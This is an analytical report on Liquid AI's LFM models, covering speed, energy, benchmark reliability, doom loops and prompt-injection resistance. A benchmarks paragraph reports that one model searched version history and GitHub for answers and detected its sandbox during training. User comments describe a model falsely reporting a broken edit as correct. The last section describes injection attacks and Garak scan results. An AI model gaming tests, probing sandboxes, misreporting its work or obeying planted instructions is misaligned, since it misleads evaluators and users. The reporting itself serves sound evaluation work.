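Tokens per second can also mislead, because models split text differently. LFM2's original vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens breaks Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai into many small pieces. Smith and colleagues doubled the vocabulary for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, and the same Thai text then took a quarter as many tokens. The count for Hindi fell by a factor of 2.4, while English stayed about the same. The larger vocabulary slightly reduces tokens per second, since the model has to score twice as many candidates for each token,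 but they estimate that the model writes Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast per character.

### The October 2026 models

In 2026 the company continued to compare its models with Qwen3-1.7B. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that, in the company's tests, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking generated text about twice as fast as Qwen3-1.7B and used around 45% less memory.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), released on 13 October, reports that the model runs up to 1.7 times as fast as comparable mixture-of-experts models on a user's own device, reaching 184 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max. One of the models in the same post, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses about 50% more parameters per token, so having fewer weights to fetch could account for most of a 1.7-fold lead over it. Liquid AI also had the new model write out a chain of reasoning before every answer, partly because it generates text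 so quickly. At 184 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take about 11 seconds, so some of the extra speed goes into longer answers instead of shorter waits.

Two weeks later, Liquid AI said that LFM3-1.7B matches LFM2-1.2B's speed "per parameter" on short prompts and is about 25% faster with 8K tokens in context. LFM3-1.7B has roughly 40% more parameters, so if the company multiplied speed by parameter count, the new model's raw speed is about 30% lower than LFM2-1.2B's on short prompts and 12% lower at 8K. That may be a good trade for a more capable model.

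The gain at 8K is consistent with LFM3's smaller share of global attention layers. But the model accepts up to 256K tokens. If its six global layers have the same key-value dimensions as those of LFM2-1.2B, the key-value cache for a full context would take up 3 GiB at 16-bit precision, about three times the 1 GB that the company gives for the model at 4 bits.

### Outside tests

In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) timed small models checking German translations for serious errors on an Apple M4 Pro laptop. LFM2-350M took 365 milliseconds per sentence pair. Gemma-3-1B, with almost three times as many parameters, took 250, while Qwen3-0.6B took 905 and Llama-3.2-1B took 1,125. The answers were at most two tokens long, so the test mostly measured the time spent processing the input and the software's overhead. Some of these figures also conflict with others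 in the paper, which gives 400 milliseconds for Gemma in its abstract and elsewhere puts Llama below 400.

In the paper's test, LFM2-350M used by far the least memory, 0.66 GB compared with 3.72 GB for Gemma. These figures match the size of the weights alone, at two bytes per parameter for LFM2 and Llama and four for Gemma and the Qwen models, although the paper describes 16-bit precision throughout. At 16-bit precision, Gemma would need about 1.9 GB. The remaining difference comes from the number of parameters, so the test does not show how much memory the cache uses.

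Hobbyists' results are more informative about the larger models. In one oMLX user's test on an M3 Max, LFM2-24B-A2B generated 118.1 tokens per second with 1K tokens in context and 106.1 with 4K. Another user tested it on a basic M4 and got 57.0 with 1K and 50.5 with 8K. These speeds make the company's figure of 184 on the newer M5 Max believable, but neither user's results include rival models on the same machine, so they don't test the claim of a 1.7-fold lead.

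The choice of software can matter more than the architecture. On an M4 Max, the 4-bit version of LFM2.5-2.6B on Hugging Face processed prompts at only 170.6 tokens per second, not much faster than it generated text (139.2), apparently because the program processed the prompt one token at a time. The older M3 Max processed prompts at 1,235 tokens per second with a model nine times the size. In the same Hugging Face test, shrinking the weights from 3.4 GB to 2.0 GB made generation only 19% faster, so fetching weights was not the only limit on speed.

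A mixture-of-experts model fetches only some of its parameters for each token but has to store all of them. The 8-bit version of LFM2.5-8B-A1B takes 9.4 GB and does not fit on an iPhone, according to Hugging Face's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, even though the model uses only 1.5 billion parameters for each token.

### Servers

A server that handles many requests together can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, but each request needs its own cache. In the technical report, Liquid AI says it does not claim LFM2's design is optimal for large batches on servers.

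A small cache should still help when a chip serves many requests at once. In the M5 test, memory grew by about 20 KB per token. At that rate, 1,024 simultaneous requests of 1,536 tokens each would need about 30 GB of cache. A version with attention in all 40 layers would need around 120 GB, more than a single Nvidia H100 chip holds. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B* reports that the model processed about 26,800 tokens per second on one H100 with up to 1,536 tokens per request, ahead of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. That rate counts both input and output tokens. If all requests ran to their full length, a third of the tokens were output, and each user received fewer than 9 output tokens per second.

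For LFM2.5-24B-A2B, Liquid AI reports up to 21,000 output tokens per second on one Nvidia B300. The B300 is newer than the chip used for the earlier result, and the new figure excludes input tokens, so comparing the two results does not show how much the model itself improved.

Small machines gain less from batching. On the M5, four simultaneous requests raised LFM2-24B-A2B's total writing speed from 71.3 to 124.0 tokens per second, so each user got less than half the original speed. On the M4, the total rose only from 57.0 to 69.4. One likely reason is that different requests use different experts, so the computer has to fetch more weights.

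### Energy

In the July 2025 press release, Liquid AI said that LFM2 had set new records in energy efficiency. It gave no figures in joules or watts, and the performance tests in the technical report measure only speed. Speed is a poor measure of energy efficiency, because energy per token is power draw divided by tokens generated per second. A model that generates 60 tokens per second at 6 watts uses 0.1 joules per token, while one that generates 40 tokens per second at 3 watts is slower but uses 0.075 joules per token.

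Research on other models makes an energy saving plausible. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes a hybrid built from Mamba2 layers, with a KV cache in only 4 of its 25 sequence-mixing layers. The hybrid used less than half the energy of a model with grouped-query attention, but only with large batches and answers of 16,000 tokens. A smaller cache saves little when a single phone user gets short answers, because most of the energy then goes to fetching the weights.

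Two studies compared the energy use of models on small devices, but neither tested a Liquid AI model. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, using the phone's own battery readings. A mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters used about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion. Liquid AI's LFM2-8B-A1B would probably save energy in the same way, but because of its experts, not its convolutions. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) estimated the energy use of 25 models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. IBM's Granite4 Tiny Hybrid, which combines experts with Mamba layers, generated 0.90 tokens per joule, a strong result for a model with 7 billion parameters.

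## Answer quality and reliability in company and outside tests

Liquid AI's claim that LFM2 is twice as fast as Qwen3-1.7B assumes that the two models' answers are similar in quality, and most of the evidence for that similarity comes from Liquid AI itself.

### How Liquid AI scores its models

An evaluation harness is software that gives a model benchmark questions, extracts the answers from the text it writes, and scores them. In 2024, Liquid AI used a public harness from the research group EleutherAI for LFM1. For LFM2, it used its own harness, with its own rules for extracting answers. The company says in the LFM2 technical report that it did this because small models often get the format of an answer wrong. For example, if a question asks for a letter after the word "Answer" and the model writes "It must be C, since the others are acids", a strict harness marks the answer wrong because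 the letter isn't in the expected place.

A harness that tolerates more formatting mistakes probably gives a better picture of what a small model knows. But engineers usually decide which mistakes to tolerate after looking at answers that the harness wrongly rejected, and Liquid AI's engineers presumably see their own models' answers most often. Their rules could therefore raise LFM2's scores more than its rivals' scores, even if nobody intended that.

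Liquid AI also plots speed against quality in a chart, where quality is an unweighted average of benchmarks that it chose. The choice matters a great deal, because the gap between LFM2-1.2B and Qwen3-1.7B varies so much from test to test:

| Test | What it measures | LFM2-1.2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying instructions such as a word limit | 74.89 | 73.98 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with up to ten options | 19.71 | 43.04 |
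| MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 42.40 | 70.00 |

Guessing would score roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro, so LFM2-1.2B beat chance by about 10 points and Qwen3-1.7B by about 33. "Similar quality" fairly describes how well the two models follow instructions, but not their knowledge or mathematical ability.

These results don't show that short convolutions are bad at mathematics, because the models were also trained differently. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on 11 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the larger Qwen3-1.7B took nearly five times as much. The two companies also used different data and fine-tuning methods. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require training both designs the same way. Liquid AI came closer to this in its architecture search, but outsiders cannot repeat the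 internal evaluations it relied on.

### The October 2026 scores

Liquid AI tested LFM2.5-24B-A2B on 16 benchmarks against three other mixture-of-experts models. The strongest of the three was the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It and Liquid AI's model each won eight benchmarks, counting a lead of 0.01 points as a win.

| Test | What it measures | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Tasks in business apps | 27.69 | 8.72 |
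| LiveClaw | Agent tasks | 48.09 | 38.19 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 74.69 | 64.21 |
| BFCLv4 | Calling software tools | 65.01 | 65.00 |
| WebArena Verified | Tasks in a web browser | 26.75 | 37.62 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.42 | 83.69 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 51.00 | 66.20 |

The model also learned to cheat during training. On some tasks it searched a project's version history or sites such as GitHub for the final answer, and it detected that it was running in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Liquid AI tightened the sandboxes and says all published scores come from sealed ones. Otherwise, a high coding score could partly have reflected the model's skill at finding answers.

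Two weeks later, Liquid AI published 29 rows of scores for LFM3-1.7B. The model beat its larger predecessor, LFM2.5-2.6B, in 28 of them.

| Test | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (public) | 41.29 | 0.94 | 8.67 | 15.10 |
| WebArena-Verified | 38.42 | 3.02 | 21.92 | 28.94 |
| BFCL V4 | 71.39 | 55.89 | 55.12 | 62.83 |
| IFBench | 73.03 | 60.48 | 38.16 | 48.84 |
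| SWE-bench Verified | 43.40 | 18.00 | 41.20 | 51.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.37 | 57.78 | 75.76 | 80.40 |
| RULER at 128K tokens | 65.56 | 1.15 | 84.63 | 87.11 |
| Average of all 29 rows | 49.37 | 31.55 | 39.27 | 47.24 |

Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than LFM3-1.7B in 15 of the 29 rows but has a lower average because of one benchmark, AA-Omniscience. That benchmark fills three rows: an overall index, the share of correct answers, and a score for avoiding made-up ones. Without those rows, the averages are 51.20 for LFM3-1.7B and 51.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Tying with a model more than five times its size would still be an impressive result for LFM3-1.7B.

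AA-Omniscience bears on reliability because it asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. LFM3-1.7B answered 7.1% correctly and about 6.6% wrongly, and declined the remaining 86%, for an index of 0.50. Qwen3.5-9B got 13.2% right but about 41% wrong, for an index of −28. LFM3-1.7B therefore has less factual knowledge but rarely gives wrong answers on this test, a big change from LFM2.5-2.6B, which got about 42% wrong. Its users will need to give it a search tool or their own documents, as Liquid AI recommends for knowledge-heavy work with LFM2.5-24B-A2B.

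Claw-Eval, a test of agent tasks, also gives evidence on reliability. LFM3-1.7B scored 68.64 on average but only 51.40 on "pass^3", a stricter measure that normally requires success on all three attempts. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 66.53 to 51.87, so the two models are about equally consistent.

It is hard to tell how much of LFM3's improvement comes from its new layers, because Liquid AI changed the architecture, the training text and the practice with tools all at once. The gains suggest that training was responsible, since the score on AutomationBench rose by 40 points while the score on GPQA Diamond rose by less than six. A generally better architecture would probably have raised scores more evenly. LFM3-1.7B also beat LFM2.5-24B-A2B on BFCL and WebArena, though the older model has 14 times as many parameters.

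### Recall from long texts

RULER tests whether a model can retrieve facts hidden in a long text and do related tasks, such as following a chain of references. LFM2.5-2.6B accepts 128K tokens, but it scored 1.15 out of 100 on RULER at that length. It also scored 6.00 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where LFM3-1.7B scored 52.83.

In its earlier post *Introducing LFM-7B*, Liquid AI called a context length "effective" only if the model scored above 85.6 on RULER at that length. By that rule, Qwen3.5-9B is the only model in the LFM3 comparison that can use 128K tokens effectively. At that length, Qwen3.5-4B narrowly misses the threshold and LFM3-1.7B falls well short of it, although LFM3-1.7B accepts twice as many tokens.

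LFM3-1.7B scored far better than LFM2.5-2.6B, even though it appears to have fewer global attention layers. It has six, compared with eight in LFM2-2.6B, whose design LFM2.5-2.6B appears to share. The short convolutions may still limit recall, since they leave distant recall to the attention layers, but the number of those layers doesn't explain the improvement. It may come from training on long texts or from LFM3's new way of encoding word order, which leaves part of each global attention head free to match content at any distance.

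At least one user noticed the weakness before Liquid AI published the figure. In a comment under Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (August 2026), the user wrote that the model "feels great in the initial part of the context but falls apart later" and wondered whether any evaluation was showing the problem. The post included 12 benchmarks, but not RULER.

### Outside scores and a disputed table

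Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests AI models, gave LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking 2.7 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score, and 1.4 on its Coding Index, according to Design for Online's *LiquidAI*, a page that republishes the firm's results. The model got 41.8% on IFBench, 33.9% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, and 4.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Low scores on hard tests are to be expected, because the model, released in January 2026, is one of Liquid AI's smallest. The IFBench score shows the same strength in following instructions that appears in Liquid AI's own tables.

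Liquid AI's tables include scores on AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which are also Artificial Analysis's tests. Liquid AI reported these scores itself, so they are not independent results, and its choice of settings could have affected them.

A group that tried to reproduce the August scores for LFM2.5-2.6B got a lower score on BFCLv4. Its full run, with 5,217 valid results, scored the model at 49.43, while Liquid AI had published 56.88. In a public request on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page, the group asked for the exact software versions, prompts and answer-extraction settings. It also pointed to a mismatch in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Liquid AI's code sets it to 0.001, but the software raises this to 0.01. Both values are so close to zero that the mismatch probably doesn't explain a seven-point gap. The request had no public reply by 27 August 2026.

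The group's other, more serious finding came from testing Qwen3.5-4B on IFStruct, which checks whether output follows a required structure. Liquid AI appears to have devised this test, since its *News and Updates* includes a June 2026 engineering post about it. With the same random seeds, the model scored 86.00, 61.50 and 16.00 when the group changed only the settings for its reasoning and for separating that reasoning from the final answer. If the harness passes the reasoning to the checker along with the answer, a correctly structured answer can fail.

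Liquid AI had published 36.25 for Qwen3.5-4B on this test. In the October table the figure is 87.05, close to the group's highest score. Several other results moved as well:

| Test | Model | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFStruct | LFM2.5-2.6B | 85.49 | 82.18 |
| IFStruct | Qwen3.5-4B | 36.25 | 87.05 |
| IFStruct | Qwen3.5-9B | 78.50 | 89.20 |
| Multi-IF | LFM2.5-2.6B | 80.07 | 84.80 |
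| Multi-IF | Qwen3.5-4B | 55.67 | 80.32 |
| Multi-IF | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.55 | 84.44 |
| IFBench | LFM2.5-2.6B | 59.17 | 60.48 |
| IFBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 48.40 | 38.16 |
| IFBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 56.47 | 48.84 |

In August, Liquid AI wrote that LFM2.5-2.6B "tops every instruction-following benchmark here". In the October figures, both Qwen models beat it on IFStruct, and its lead over Qwen3.5-9B on Multi-IF shrinks from 17.5 points to 0.4. Changes to the tests may account for some of this. Any errors don't all favour Liquid AI's models, since the Qwen scores on IFBench fell. But test settings can produce differences of 10 or even 20 points in these tables, so a small lead is weak evidence until outsiders can reproduce it.

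Liquid AI's own BFCLv4 score for LFM2.5-2.6B hardly changed, from 56.88 to 55.89. The disagreement with the outside group on that test remains unexplained.

### What users found

Informal tests carry less weight but cover things that benchmarks miss. In a May 2026 Hacker News thread, one user reported trying LFM2.5-8B-A1B on a bug-fixing benchmark still in development. It fixed about 12% of the bugs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an older and smaller model, fixed about 50%. Others replied that Liquid AI's model is not meant for coding. The objection is fair because the Qwen model is specialized for coding, a difference the user had acknowledged. The user did not give the number of bugs or the settings, so the result is only a rough indication.

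Two other users in the thread ran the model in OpenCode, a coding agent, and reported a problem that the objection doesn't cover. One found it "borderline incapable" of calling tools, which is what Liquid AI says these models are for. The other suspected that OpenCode's long instructions caused the problem. Liquid AI later trained LFM2.5-24B-A2B inside OpenCode, among other agents, and the model scored 51.00 on SWE-bench Verified when run in OpenCode.

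One user in the thread, however, was delighted with the model's summary of a long transcript, and another found the model about twice as fast as Gemma 4 E2B but bad at translating into Russian. A third had tested the earlier LFM2-24B-A2B, which completed one of 20 tasks, compared with about ten for Qwen 35B-A3B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma.

A commenter on the August post said that LFM2.5-2.6B received badly formatted data from a tool and presented it as fact. Gemma 4 E4B handled a similar job without this error. Another commenter said that LFM2.5-2.6B overwrote a whole file and repeatedly reported that the edit was correct, even after rereading the file. Such mistakes are worse in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent's next step builds on the wrong result.

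### Doom loops

Small reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they reach their length limit. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) calls this a doom loop and describes how one develops. A model that is unsure how to continue falls back on words that were very common in its training, such as "So" or "Alternatively". These lead it back into reasoning it has already written. Each repetition makes the next more likely, because language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them.

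The model can't easily escape a loop once each token makes the next one very likely. If every token of a 20-token phrase has a 90% probability of following the previous one, the model has a 12% probability (0.9²⁰) of repeating the whole phrase. At 99% per token, that probability is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Developers usually run reasoning models at a low temperature, which makes the most likely token even more likely.

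A common remedy is to penalise all repetition while the model writes, but this can make answers worse, since good answers also repeat words. Liquid AI's method, Antidoom, changes the model's preferences only at the point where a loop begins:

1. Run the model on prompts that tend to cause loops, and find passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
2. Take the first token of the first repeat as the rejected choice.
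3. Collect up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions for that position.
4. Train the model to prefer these alternatives there, while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible.

The team also limited how often the most common problem words appeared in the training data, because a word like "Wait" can introduce a useful revision, and suppressing it too strongly makes the reasoning worse.

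In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the training cut the share of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts that ended in loops from 10.2% to 1.4%, a drop of 86%. Liquid AI advertises cuts of up to 90% for reasoning models in general. Benchmark scores also rose, which makes sense because a looping model never reaches an answer. The remaining loops could still matter for agents. At 1.4% per call, an agent that made 50 equally hard calls would have about an even chance of at least one loop, though ordinary requests should cause fewer. Nothing in Liquid AI's explanation is specific to its architecture, so the method should also work on transformers.

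### Prompt injection and the decision models

Liquid AI has promoted its d1 decision models as better at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's files. A decision model answers set questions about a document, image or recording and gives a probability for each answer, instead of writing freely.

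The design could help, because a model that can only choose between "approve" and "reject" can't send anyone's files anywhere. But an attacker may only need the model to choose wrongly, and a line of hidden text in a job application could still turn a "reject" into an "approve".

Liquid AI's latest figures come from *d1.2* (2026), which reports that d1.2-ultra scored 75 on Artificial Analysis's Decision Index, two points ahead of the previous best decision model. It also reports a calibration error of 0.8 points over 22,505 questions, compared with 7.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so answers that d1.2-ultra gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. A business can use the stated confidence to send doubtful cases to a person, but if an instruction planted in a document makes the model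 confidently wrong, that case won't be sent. These figures don't measure resistance to planted instructions. Testing that would mean asking the same questions about clean documents and about copies with planted instructions, then counting how many answers change.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has results from Garak, an automated scanner, for LFM2-24B-A2B, one of Liquid AI's general language models. In one kind of attack, Garak adds text telling the model to abandon its task and print a set phrase. The model resisted 82 of 256 attempts with long prompts, 58 of 256 with phrases about killing humans, and 35 of 256 with phrases about hating humans (AVID, 2026). Overall, more than three quarters of these attacks succeeded. But when Garak embedded instructions in material that the model was processing, the model resisted 167 of 168 attempts (AVID, 2026). That attack is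 closer to the email example, so the result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of document. The scans did not test d1, so they neither support nor contradict the company's claim about it.
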